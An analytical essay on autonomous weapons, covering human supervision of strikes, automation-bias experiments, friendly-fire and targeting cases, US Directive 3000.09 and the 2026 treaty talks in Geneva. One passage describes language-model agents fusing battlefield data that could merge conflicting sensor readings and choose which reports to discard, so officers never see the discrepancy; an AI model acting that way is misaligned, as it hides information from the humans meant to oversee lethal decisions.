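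Limits on a weapon's use make the battlefield more like the test range. A ship's missile defence must handle fast objects over open water, and testers can fire target drones at it from many directions and at many speeds. Few real engagements will then fall outside the tested conditions, so w in the formula above stays small and the 3/n bound roughly holds in real use. Limiting the search area, the search time and the number of munitions also restricts the damage when something goes wrong.

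But an enemy can put a decoy inside even the smallest search area, and false satellite signals can lead a munition out of it. Limits also reduce the number of weapons exposed at one time to a flaw that the whole fleet shares, but they do not remove the flaw. And somebody has to know what is inside the area before launch. This is easy for an empty patch of sea but very hard for a road 100 kilometres behind the front, where traffic, weather and enemy disguises change from week to week and test results go out of date soonest.

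## What a human supervisor adds

Without a supervisor, a weapon's tests and limits have to prevent every mistake. A supervisor could catch some of the mistakes that these don't prevent, so what an army loses by removing supervisors depends on how many mistakes supervisors catch. Supervisors can fail by approving whatever the machine proposes, or by overruling it when it is right.

### What a supervisor needs

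A supervisor needs enough time, a working link to the weapon, some information from a source other than the machine, an understanding of how the machine goes wrong, and the authority to refuse. Even if any of these is missing, the army can still assign someone to supervise the weapon and call it supervised.

A missing communications link or a lack of time is fairly easy to notice, because the veto arrives late or not at all. Other gaps are easier to overlook. Suppose an officer has five minutes to decide whether to approve an attack on a lorry labelled "military, 94 per cent". If the screen shows nothing else about the lorry, the officer has no grounds for refusing. An officer who does not know that the software was trained on pictures taken in summer will trust the 94 per cent as much in snow as in sunshine. And if refusing requires a written explanation to a colonel while approving takes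 one click, the officer will probably refuse only when the mistake is obvious.

Bode and Huelss (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, argue that people find it increasingly hard to doubt a machine's output when they have no other information to contest it with. Newer software may make this worse. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, considers AI agents built on language models that would combine battlefield data for commanders. Such an agent might receive a radar reading of a vehicle at 45 miles an hour and a camera reading of 38, and decide that both show the same vehicle. If there were two vehicles, the officer would see only one on the map and never learn that the readings differed. The agent can also choose which sensor to consult next and which reports to discard. Davidovic concludes that armies cannot justifiably use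 such agents for this work in lethal operations under current and foreseeable conditions, even if a person gives final approval for every strike. It is unclear how far armies have got with them, but the US defence department's AI strategy of January 2026 includes plans to use agents for tasks up to and including "kill chain execution".

### A thousand proposed strikes

Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 strikes, of which 50 would hit the wrong target. A supervisor who catches 60 per cent of the errors leaves 20 wrong strikes, while a rushed supervisor who catches 10 per cent leaves 45. Supervisors also block some valid strikes by mistake. If either supervisor blocks 5 per cent of the 950 valid strikes, the army loses about 48 of those strikes.

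Supervision is worth its cost if:

c × W × H > b × V × M + K

Here W is the number of wrong strikes the machine proposes, c is the share the supervisor catches, and H is the harm a wrong strike does. V is the number of valid strikes, b is the share the supervisor blocks, and M is the military value of a valid strike. K covers staff and delay. If it ignores K, the army can work out how many valid strikes it gives up for each wrong strike it prevents.

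| Supervision | Wrong strikes stopped | Valid strikes lost | Valid strikes lost per wrong strike stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: catches 60%, blocks 5% | 30 of 50 | 48 | 1.6 |
| Rushed: catches 10%, blocks 5% | 5 of 50 | 48 | 9.5 |
| Approves everything | 0 of 50 | 0 | No benefit |
| Two careful supervisors, working independently, either of whom can block | 42 of 50 | 93 | 2.2 |
| Careful, but the machine proposes only 5 wrong strikes in 1,000 | 3 of 5 | 50 | 17 |

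Giving up one or two lorries seems a small loss if it prevents a wrong strike that would kill a family. The loss is often smaller than the table suggests, because a crew may be able to look at a blocked target again and attack it an hour later, but nobody can reverse a killing. The army also can't freely decide how many targets it is willing to give up to prevent wrong strikes, since the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets.

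The last row contains the best argument for removing supervisors. As the machine improves, the supervisor has fewer errors to catch, but one who blocks one valid strike in twenty still prevents about 50 valid strikes. Once the machine is accurate enough, the supervisor does more harm than good, at least on average.

But that average leaves out the possibility of a shared flaw that makes the machine's errors come all at once. A supervisor who blocks the first three errors and then stops the whole operation prevents far more harm than one would expect from a catch rate of 60 per cent.

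The catch rate also depends on whether the supervisor has information the machine lacks. If both have only the same blurred picture, the officer may well make the same mistake as the software. A second camera angle, or a call to a scout who knows the road, could help more than another officer looking at the same screen.

### What experiments have found

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to rely on it.

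Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants had to identify ten aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice said to come from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after advice from the AI. The share rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most.

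Participants with a little knowledge therefore relied on the machine most. But people who cannot do a task have good reason to change their answers when given advice, and on average participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US military academy, West Point, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets scored 77 per cent in practice and the comparison group 52 per cent. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores.

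The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds analysed. That figure probably overstates their distrust. The 516 rounds analysed for the cadets roughly equal all the rounds in which they had AI advice at the easier level, so they seem to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. In such rounds, a cadet who kept a correct answer would be counted as rejecting correct advice.

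In a simulated drone war, people often deferred to a robot whose advice was random. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 135 participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as containing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which it had been. A robot, which had told them it could be wrong, agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. They then chose whether to fire a missile. A second experiment found the same tendency to defer.

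The participants in the drone simulation had to judge the robot's opinion using only a fading memory, while the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. This probably explains part of the difference and suggests that supervisors resist bad advice better when they can check it.

The most realistic of these studies found no evidence of automation bias. The abstract of "Black Box Warfare", reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel who used a replica of a real targeting system. One of the researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the machine, especially if many civilians were at risk. More detailed information removed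 the difference. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

An officer who is reluctant to approve strikes is not necessarily good at finding errors. One who distrusts every proposal from the machine will stop some of the 50 wrong strikes but also many of the 950 valid ones. The Israeli result makes it less likely that officers simply approve everything, but it does not show what share of the wrong strikes they stop.

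Research outside the military also gives mixed results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks that suited their expertise. Several of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task and may have hurried.

None of these experiments tested a tired officer checking the five-hundredth target of a shift after 499 good ones. The advice in the aircraft and drone experiments was wrong about half the time, whereas the machine in the invented example is right 95 per cent of the time. That higher accuracy probably makes a supervisor's job harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of earlier studies, which found that people make more such errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

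The evidence is thinnest for supervision in the strict sense, where the weapon fires unless somebody stops it. The danger there is that the supervisor does nothing because no alarm has sounded, and the West Point experiment could not measure that. There is some evidence from cars. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The driver was watching a film and had ignored several warnings to hold the wheel when the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The American road safety regulator later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part.

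### Patriot, the Vincennes and two human decisions

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that can both leave identification to the crew, suggest targets, or fire by themselves unless a person stops them. The two services used them very differently, and both services killed people by mistake.

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. The system had mistaken one of the aircraft, a British Tornado, for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Army guidance made automatic fire the default because incoming ballistic missiles leave little time to decide. But Kahn and colleagues note that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. Training had consisted of "rote drills", and crews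 had come to trust the system after its success in the 1991 Gulf War. They quote a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with a badly trained crew is "de facto a fully automated system".

Accounts differ on what the crews could have known. Bode and Huelss write that they lacked the information to question the machine competently, while War on the Rocks describes them as trusting its classifications over human observations that contradicted them. The remedy is better displays and communications if the crews had no other information, or different training if they had it and ignored it. A Pentagon review in 2005 blamed a series of human and machine failures, including displays, software and procedures that did not suit the mission, so both remedies were probably necessary.

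The Navy trained its Aegis crews to rely on their own judgment. When the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the crew reported a descending military aircraft, although Aegis had correctly registered a climbing civilian one. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had received intelligence warning of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the Stark, the year before. In this case, the 290 people on board the airliner might have lived if the crew had relied on the Aegis data.

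Aegis might not have spared them in automatic mode, because it fires at whatever meets conditions that people have set, and a crew expecting an attack might have set those conditions badly. A rule that the ship could fire only if the crew and the machine both identified the target as hostile would have been more likely to spare them.

Soldiers also attack the wrong people when no autonomous weapon is involved. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and the snipers and the machine-gun team reported movement. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they wounded two of their own side. Ramos thinks software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have helped, but that a person should still decide in close combat. A child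 crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and Ramos argues that telling which requires an understanding of people that software lacks. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude.

Stanislav Petrov's judgment probably prevented a catastrophe in 1983, when he dismissed an alert from the Soviet missile warning system. He distrusted the system, had a few minutes to think, and knew enough about nuclear strategy to find it odd that an American attack would begin with so few missiles. The Patriot crews had less time and much weaker reasons for doubt.

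These cases cannot show whether people or machines make more mistakes. Investigators study disasters, but an officer who sees a school at a proposed target and rejects it usually leaves no record for historians. Armies do not normally publish how many of a machine's proposals their officers reject, or how many of those rejections were right. Without those figures, nobody can fill in the table above for a real unit.

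### Target lists in Gaza and Iran

Sharma (2024) recounts in *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* that two linked news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported in April 2024 on Lavender, an Israeli program for identifying suspected militants in Gaza. According to "Black Box Warfare", as quoted by a reader under Schneier's post, Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war, and operators reportedly approved some in as little as 20 seconds.

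The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. An article in JUSTICE, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, likewise describes procedural safeguards and a culture of critical use in the Israeli forces. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports that reviews lasted seconds were probably incorrect. They attribute the results to the confidence level Israeli commanders had chosen to accept, relying on later reporting by the Washington Post.

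If that is right, longer reviews would not have solved the whole problem. An officer who spends an hour confirming that a target meets the commander's standard will still approve it if the standard is too low.

But if the 20-second reviews did happen, a shortage of staff is a poor excuse for them. Reviewing 37,000 targets takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 3,100 hours at five minutes each. About fifteen officers could do the longer reviews in five weeks, and an army that can bomb thousands of buildings can find that many.

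Critics think such reviews did harm by making the bombing look careful. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. War on the Rocks makes the less disputed point that a ready-made list narrows what the reviewer considers. The officer decides whether to strike the house on the screen and may never consider striking something else, or nothing.

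The number of targets matters even if every one is lawful. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds a hundred targets in a year with an AI system that finds fifty a day. Armies have often held back from attacks that the law allowed, partly because they could not find or process more targets. A supervisor who checks only whether each target is lawful will not restore that restraint, so somebody also has to be able to decide that the army has destroyed enough.

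In the war with Iran in 2026, American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, thanks partly to AI, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). That is one every 86 seconds, but planners can prepare a list months ahead and many teams can work at once, so the rate is a poor guide to how long anyone spent on each target. The number of people involved may matter more. Before the war, an American army corps of twenty people using the Maven targeting software had matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 Iraq war, according to Kahn and colleagues. Any of those two thousand might have noticed something wrong, even though most of them were not there to object to strikes.

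An American strike in that war hit a girls' school in southern Iran and killed at least 157 people, most of them pupils. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* reports that outdated intelligence, not AI, was probably responsible. A supervisor with the same intelligence would have approved the strike however long the review lasted, but one with a recent picture of the building might have stopped it. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a hearing in Washington in September warned that AI may propose targets faster than people can authenticate them. Authentication can catch outdated intelligence only if people compare the target with recent evidence, which takes longer than rereading the file.

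### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. This person is usually the nearest operator, who may have had little control over what happened. Blaming the operator protects the system's reputation and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

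One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice made the aircraft's speed readings inconsistent, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots then stalled the plane. The pilots made mistakes, but Kahn and colleagues note that a flurry of alarms made the problem very hard to recognise, and that years of automated flying may have weakened the skills the pilots needed. Blaming only the pilots leaves out the designers of the alarms and the airline that decided how much hand-flying the pilots practised.

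A supervisor of weapons could easily end up in the same position. Suppose an officer approves 400 targets in one shift and one of them is a bus full of refugees. The log shows her name and when she approved the target, but it may not show that she had one picture and 20 seconds, or that her commander had complained about delays the day before. Whatever a court would decide about her guilt, the army can publicly attribute both the decision and the mistake to a human.

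*Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on how people who oversee drones judge moral responsibility, deliberately created a situation in which the human supervisor could act but could not prevent the outcome. Participants watched a drone fly until an alarm sounded and control passed to them, then had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. In the final round, every available action led to a crash.

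People can also blame the machine instead of its supervisor. Kahn and colleagues observe that people often blame the software after crashes involving automated cars. A study published by the Australian Army Research Centre describes the worry that soldiers who can blame a machine will take less care. Officers could rely on the machine because they expect it to be blamed, and the army could still blame the officers afterwards.

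Ramos's mistake was different. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. He knew the people whose reports he relied on and could have told them to hold fire, so it was reasonable to hold him responsible. It is fair to hold a supervisor responsible only if they had a comparable chance to get the decision right.

### Remove the supervisor or repair the supervision

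Some people conclude from this that armies should remove supervisors. They argue that a rushed officer catches few errors, blocks some good strikes, slows the weapon down and uses scarce staff. Worse, commanders who believe that somebody is checking may accept a wider search area or a weaker test than they otherwise would. These critics therefore consider an openly unsupervised weapon with tight limits safer than a badly supervised one with loose limits.

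The point about reassurance is strong. But the argument rests on comparing an unsupervised weapon with supervision at its worst, and an army can often improve supervision. In the invented example, raising the supervisor's catch rate from 10 to 60 per cent reduces the wrong strikes from 45 to 20. Halving the machine's errors while keeping the rushed supervisor would save slightly fewer people, leaving between 22 and 23 wrong strikes.

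Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, consistent design, and regular reviews of an organisation's rules as the technology changes. The experiments and accidents suggest more specific changes. Officers could record their own view of a target before they see the machine's answer, as participants did in the aircraft experiment, so that they can compare the two. The display could include the pictures and reports behind each proposal and flag any that conflict. Commanders could limit the number of targets per hour and stop treating refusals as failures.

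An army could also measure how often its supervisors catch errors by adding known false targets to the list. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using X-ray machines that sometimes insert the image of a weapon into the scan of an ordinary suitcase. This keeps screeners alert and shows what share of the weapons they catch. In the military version, the software would have to block strikes on the false targets, and commanders would have to slow the process down if supervisors missed too many.

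An officer who looks away delays an attack if the weapon needs approval for each strike, but lets it through if the weapon fires unless somebody objects. ARI argues that the second arrangement, supervision "on the loop", fails under realistic conditions, partly because of automation bias and shortened decision times. When there are minutes to spare, as with a parked radar or a house on a target list, an army that wants to avoid wrong strikes should therefore require approval rather than rely on a veto.

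Better training and displays cannot always make supervision effective. Training cannot give a ship's crew enough time to study five missiles that will arrive within seconds, and a display does not help if jamming has cut the link. In those conditions, people who favor removing supervision are right that a nominal supervisor adds nearly nothing. The military should then plan, test and limit the weapon as an unsupervised one, and should not keep an officer beside it to take the blame.

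## National rules and treaty talks

Apart from the treaties on mines, no international agreement specifically bans unsupervised weapons, so an army that wants such a weapon mainly has to satisfy its own government. The United States has published unusually detailed rules, which people in Washington often describe as stricter than they are.

### How Directive 3000.09 works

The American rules are in Directive 3000.09, an internal order of the defense department. Ash Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The current version dates from January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, goes through the current version line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*.

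Under the text itself, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that the directive does not define. Suppose the US Army wants to buy the loitering munition from the valley example. Officials would take these steps:

1. They decide whether the munition is autonomous. It is only "semi-autonomous" if it will engage nothing but individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. A munition with one mode that waits for approval and another that picks its own targets counts as autonomous.
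2. They check whether the intended use is exempt from senior review.
3. If it is not, three people must approve the munition before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior officer.
4. Before troops receive it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.
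5. A later version needs new approvals if its software, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures fall outside what the reviewers approved.

At the first approval, reviewers mostly examine designs and plans. They must verify that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets, and that the munition will stay within the time and area its users intend. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. At the second approval, they need a finished legal review and tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action. Operators must have proper training and a display they can understand, and engineers must be able to reprogram the munition quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Someone must also watch for changes on the battlefield that could make it fail.

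A careful reviewer could in this way catch many of the problems that worry testers. But the directive sets no maximum failure rate. The standard of proof depends on how bad an unintended strike would be, which leaves a lot to the judgment of the three people signing.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review but still need the ordinary approvals. These include supervised weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and supervised weapons that defend uncrewed craft. Both exemptions apply only to weapons that target objects rather than people, so a ship's missile defence is exempt but a sentry gun that selects infantry is not. Non-lethal devices that disable equipment without physical force are also exempt, and the directive does not cover mines.

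The last exempt group is semi-autonomous weapons, including some that nobody can stop after launch. A missile in this group may lock on to its target after launch, with no link to its crew, as long as the crew's procedures make it likely that only the targets they selected will be in its view. Such a missile does not need the review, but a supervised drone that searches for and attacks soldiers does. Whether a weapon needs review depends mainly on who selects the target, and much less on whether anyone can call off the strike.

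Any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". A waiver does not lift the directive's general requirements on testing, human judgment and compliance with the law of war. The Institute for Law & AI lists a policy on these waivers among the notable AI provisions of the 2026 defence act.

### Whether a person has to approve each strike

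Many people believe the directive keeps a human in the loop. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the directive as requiring human oversight of autonomous weapons.

The text contains no such requirement. An unsupervised weapon needs the senior approvals, but it does not need a supervisor.

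Two other provisions come closer to requiring live control. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its users intended, it must either end the engagement or get more input from an operator. A munition without a communications link can comply by shutting itself down. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also call for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behave in unintended ways. Reviewers might disagree about whether a timer and a boundary are enough for a munition that nobody can reach after launch.

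Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy and co-wrote the paper on the aircraft-identification experiments, told reporters in 2023 that "the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". According to Breaking Defense, he added that the directive does not cover early scientific and technical research. Human Rights Watch, in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), accepts that the Pentagon is serious about having a process, but calls the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

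The more often reviewers refuse approval, the greater an obstacle the review is. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it has applied the directive. Without a public record of approvals, refusals and waivers, outsiders cannot tell whether the review is demanding or a formality.

### Attempts to change the American rules in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* adds that the Pentagon must review the directive every year after that. Before the memorandum, according to Horowitz, the Pentagon had to reissue, update or cancel a directive only every ten years.

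A yearly review makes sense for rules about software that changes every few months, but it also gives each administration more chances to loosen them. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger that a rapid revision could pose to American and allied troops. He asked what the department would do to reduce the risks if it shortened testing, sped up fielding or limited commanders' judgment.

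The revision was probably late, since Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, still treated the existing review as current on 23 September. They agree that the review can be too slow, because a supplier may finish the next version of its software before testers have finished with the last one. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development instead of starting at the end. This could save time without removing any checks. But companies would decide whether to use the advisers' input, and an adviser who has helped to shape a weapon may find it harder to recommend that the army reject it.

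The Senate Armed Services Committee, by contrast, finished a draft of the 2027 defence bill in June that would write the directive's review process into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it alone. The Arms Control Association reports that most of the language came from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. Some came from Senator Mark Kelly's bill on human judgment in the use of force, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026), introduced on 4 June.

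The draft also fills in what human judgment involves. Weapons would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an engagement
- include fail-safes that enable manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The incident database mentioned earlier is part of the same draft. Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) quotes the committee's summary, which also mentions "prohibited uses". One is using AI or autonomy to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft does not include a ban on AI choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

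According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the measure would also prohibit applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This repeats the directive's loose phrase and does not clearly ban unsupervised weapons. Small Wars Journal therefore overstates the measure's effect in reporting that it would stop the Pentagon from removing people from the "kill chain". The list of features would restrict unsupervised weapons more than the ban would. On a literal reading, the law would rule out a munition that has no link after launch, since it can hardly allow supervision or intervention. On a looser reading, the Pentagon could buy a munition with a radio and send it somewhere the radio does not work. The draft also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

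The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9, and the House passed its own version on 22 July. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called the negotiated text. The House published a text the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two still differ. Neither text becomes law until both chambers pass the same version and the president signs it.

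It is unclear whether the June rules survived these negotiations. In the U.S. House of Representatives' text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the titles on procurement and on research and testing include sections on autonomous uncrewed boats and on access to the testing office's annual reports, but none on reviewing autonomous weapons. This is only weak evidence that negotiators dropped the rules, because Congress also puts AI provisions in later titles, such as section 1535 of the previous year's act.

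### China, Russia, Britain, Israel and Ukraine

Ukraine has the strictest written rule of these five governments. It requires a person to verify the target even when one drone intercepts another. But officials have discussed relaxing the rule, and if the test at Chasiv Yar took place, the rule did not prevent it.

Britain's position resembles the American one. In 2022 its defence ministry wrote that weapons which identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry said this could mean real-time supervision, or control through limits that people set on the weapon in advance. The second option would allow the weapon to attack without supervision.

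China has sounded much more willing to accept a ban. But in a 2018 paper for the CCW, it described the weapons it was concerned about as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in their effects, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army wants a weapon that meets all five conditions. The munition in the valley would not meet all five, because its users set its target profile and its software does not change in flight. China could therefore support a ban that uses this definition without giving up anything it is likely to build.

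Russia rejects new rules outright. According to Jurist, it argues that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and it insisted in a 2024 paper that talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The paper does not show what Russian commanders are allowed to do, and the Zaporizhzhia strike gives good reason to doubt that their rules require a human supervisor.

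Israel's best-known public assurance is that analysts examine each target independently. That assurance applies to target lists and does not settle whether a loitering munition may select a target by itself.

These statements are hard to compare because some are orders to a country's own forces and others are negotiating positions. A government may publicly call for restraint without restricting its own army, or oppose a treaty while keeping its forces under strict orders. On present evidence, only Ukraine's rule clearly requires a human to decide on the target shortly before the strike.

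### A ban on some weapons and limits on the rest

Many governments that want a treaty favour banning some autonomous weapons and limiting the use of others. The most influential version of this approach, which the ICRC proposed in 2021, would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would also ban any designed or used to attack people directly.

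States could keep the rest under several limits. Targets should be military by nature, such as tanks. Users would have to restrict the area, the duration and the number of strikes, and keep the weapon away from places where there are civilians. People would also have to be able to supervise it effectively and intervene or switch it off in time.

| Weapon | Under Directive 3000.09 | Under the ICRC's proposal |
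|---|---|---|
| Crewed ship's missile defence, with a sailor able to stop it | Exempt from senior review | Allowed within limits |
| Loitering munition that waits for a person's approval | Exempt if it has no autonomous mode | Not an autonomous weapon in this mode |
| Munition that searches alone for a military radar | Two senior approvals | Allowed only within tight limits, and hard to reconcile with the requirement to supervise |
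| Munition that searches alone for supply lorries | Two senior approvals | Probably outside the limits on targets |
| Drone that searches alone for soldiers | Two senior approvals | Banned |
| Weapon that changes what it attacks after launch | Two senior approvals, which it should struggle to get | Banned as unpredictable |

The biggest practical difference concerns lorries. A treaty that limited targets to objects that are military by nature would rule out lorries as targets, and attacking them is the mission for which armies have the best reason to remove supervision. A government that accepted the proposal would therefore give up a valuable military option.

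The ICRC's proposal would also allow a weapon to kill a tank's crew as long as its target is the tank. This rule is easier to defend as a way to protect civilians, who are unlikely to be mistaken for a tank, than as a way to respect the crew's dignity.

### How the Geneva conference lost the word "negotiate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating rules like these. The CCW's expert group had adopted a report in September, but Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that both countries had greatly weakened it.

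Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, according to Jurist. They proposed negotiating one by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were at least open to negotiating one. Løvold reports that a clear majority backed the proposal early in the week.

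Any member of the CCW can block a decision, even one that a majority supports. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening the main clauses were in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed on. The bracketed text included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". A heavily qualified sentence suggested that the new text would mainly clarify existing law and add rules only "where necessary".

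On Friday afternoon a new draft contained a proposal for a "framework protocol", which hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand. The treaty's supporters then made several concessions. The binding protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the draft no longer committed states to a treaty, but it still included a proposal to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three both had been removed. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

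Løvold mostly blames Russia for what happened on the final night, when its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States preferred voluntary norms, according to Jurist, and would have been unlikely to accept a firm treaty mandate even if Russia had given way. Løvold sympathises with the treaty's supporters, and the last sessions were closed, so Løvold's account of who objected to what relies partly on what delegates said.

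The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether the result will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the group has finished drafting. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward". That is partly true, because the previous mandate asked the experts only for elements of an instrument, and a full draft would show which rules governments can accept. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Under the new mandate, Russia and the United States can each block both the content and the legal force of the result.

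States that want to avoid the veto could go to the United Nations General Assembly, which decides by vote. In November 2025 its disarmament committee voted 156 to 5 for a resolution calling on the CCW to complete its work with a view to future negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those against. Such resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly can also adopt treaties. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, within a week of Iran, North Korea and Syria blocking consensus on it. A treaty on autonomous weapons adopted this way would still bind only the states that joined it.

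### The arguments over a treaty

Supporters of a treaty argue that states interpret existing law too differently for it to work as a limit. If one army thinks that a judgment made six hours before a strike is enough and another does not, a treaty could set the maximum time allowed between the two. A treaty would also last longer than a policy. The American president ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, whereas a state leaving a treaty usually has to give notice and explain its decision, and faces some embarrassment.

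Russia replies that the existing rules are sufficient. If so, a treaty that set them out in more detail would add few restrictions. Russia's refusal even to negotiate suggests that it expects to lose some freedom, though governments also resist treaties because they distrust how the other side's lawyers will interpret them.

Verification is a more serious problem, because a drone's hardware does not show which mode its owner will use. Investigators can learn more after a strike, as they did from the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia. A treaty could make such evidence easier to find by requiring a working link and a protected record of each engagement. A violator could still fit an antenna and never use it, or make sure no record survives.

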